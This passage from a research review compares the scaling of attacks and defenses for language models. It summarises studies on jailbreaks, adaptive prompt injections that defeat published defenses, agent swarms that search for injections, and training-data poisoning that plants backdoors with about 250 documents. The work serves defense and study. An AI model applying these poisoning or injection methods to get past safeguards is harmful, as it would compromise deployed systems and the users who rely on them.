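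Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures attacks by the computing power they use, similarly reports that size alone does not consistently make models harder to attack.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the data from Howe and colleagues, fixing the method before looking at the outcomes. The adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6). Initial training compute grew about tenfold for the same increase in size, because the models all learned from the same original data. Defense therefore took up a smaller share of total training compute as models grew.

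The two results are compatible because Canale held the strength of the test attack constant, while Howe and colleagues also considered attackers who spend more. But neither analysis varied input length, so both are better evidence about larger models than about longer context windows. The attacks were short strings of tokens, and most of the models only sorted text into categories.

### Buying resistance with reasoning

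Extra reasoning also made attacks by people harder. Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people attack OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three middle levels hardly differed. When the team reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

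The highest level about doubled the attackers' work but required extra reasoning on every request. In another test, on web pages with planted instructions, enough reasoning reduced attack success to zero in most settings, even when the attacker planted more instructions. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Later results show that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most when a model is already fairly resistant. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), more reasoning helped GPT models against one jailbreak, but gave several other leading models inconsistent protection or made them more vulnerable. When Gemma 4 26B wrote more than 1,600 tokens of reasoning, attack success fell only from 98.8% to 76.3%.

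### Attackers who know the defense

Most measurements in the table come from attacks that were not adapted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers reported success rates near zero for most of them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried.

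One of the 12 defenses repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much like the final reminders that stopped many-shot attacks with near-constant overhead. Adaptive injections succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Those attacks were not many-shot jailbreaks, but their success is a reason to doubt that the table's near-constant entry would hold against an attacker who knew about the added text.

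Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo's short inputs, so an adaptive attacker doesn't need the long documents that had defeated a version of this model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so their results show that the defenses can fail but not how little an attacker would have to spend.

Software outside the model worked better in one later test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked the model's answers allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is easiest when the software knows which secrets to look for, so it may not work as well for harm that has no fixed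 wording.

Permission limits such as CaMeL still need a comparable test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to falsify data labels and trick users into approving actions. In June, the paper described the outcome under strong attack as unknown. The "near-constant protection" in the table is inferred from the design of these defenses and has not yet been tested this way.

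Models have become harder to attack by hand. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks reused from Gray Swan's human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team then had groups of AI agents search for new attacks, sharing notes and rankings of their best attempts. In 100 simulated tasks, the agents tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

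Even the most resistant models could be tricked, and more capable attacking agents made every model tested much less resistant. The forbidden actions were mostly harmless, so the models may have been more willing to take them than dangerous actions. Google's protections outside the model were also switched off. Still, the finding weakens any comparison that assumes a fixed attacker, because better AI models also make the search for attacks more effective.

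### When more clean data doesn't help

The best evidence that attacks don't take more effort as models grow comes from the poisoning of training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Their main backdoor made the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data.

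At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean data therefore did not protect it. In similar experiments with fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

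Planting data can be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned images, would cost about $60.

Newer work supports the idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples in some settings, but the number varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a small model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent call a hidden tool. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it often worked with about 1,000 or more. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones to keep the agent from calling the tool without the trigger.

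Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Results since then are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), some backdoors survived this training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but the attacker had poisoned a fixed 0.1% of the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), later training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

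The defender's one advantage here is that the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Reading a training set once takes work proportional to its size, but it is hard to know what to look for. In a pilot by Canale, developers removed a backdoor with 128 to 256 examples when they knew its trigger, but the backdoor survived general safety training at four of five model sizes.

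These findings concern training and don't apply directly to context windows. The closest parallel is a retrieval system's document collection, where adding more documents also gave little protection against poisoned text that closely matched the question.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Whether the attack surface widens faster than defenses can cover it depends on the measure. One measure is the computing power needed to defend each input. For most defenses, this grows in proportion to the input's length or more slowly, and the amount needed per token can fall even as inputs get longer. Anthropic's newest filters use 3.5% as much computing power as its older ones, while its standard context window has grown fivefold. If that computing power is proportional to input length, checking a full window now takes about 18% as much as before.

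The defender has to pay to check every input, while the attacker pays only for attacks. If an additional check costs a tenth of a cent, a service that handles a billion requests spends a million dollars on it, even if only a handful are hostile. Filter cascades reduce this imbalance but don't remove it.

Another comparison is the time between a new capability or attack and a working defense. The history given by Kurakin and colleagues suggests a lag of roughly a year for prompt injection:

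| Kind of attack | When researchers introduced it | When leading models largely resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of injections | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
| Attacks that people or software adapt to the model | Fall 2025 | Close for human attacks on some models by fall 2026 |
| Groups of cooperating AI agents | November 2026 | Not yet |

Each new kind of attack appeared within months of models learning to resist the previous one. Some developers' defenses lag further behind. Kurakin and colleagues found very low resistance in recent open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Filters for long inputs seem to have taken even longer. Google introduced a million-token window in February 2024 but did not publish its tests of probes at that length until 2026, though it may have had unpublished defenses earlier.

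As agents read more outside sources, the risk that remains after defenses are in place grows unless the chance of harm per source falls at least as fast. A developer can therefore make filters cheaper and release them sooner, yet still leave users at greater risk. Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the expected damage even if attacks succeed just as often, because a successful attacker can steal or destroy less.
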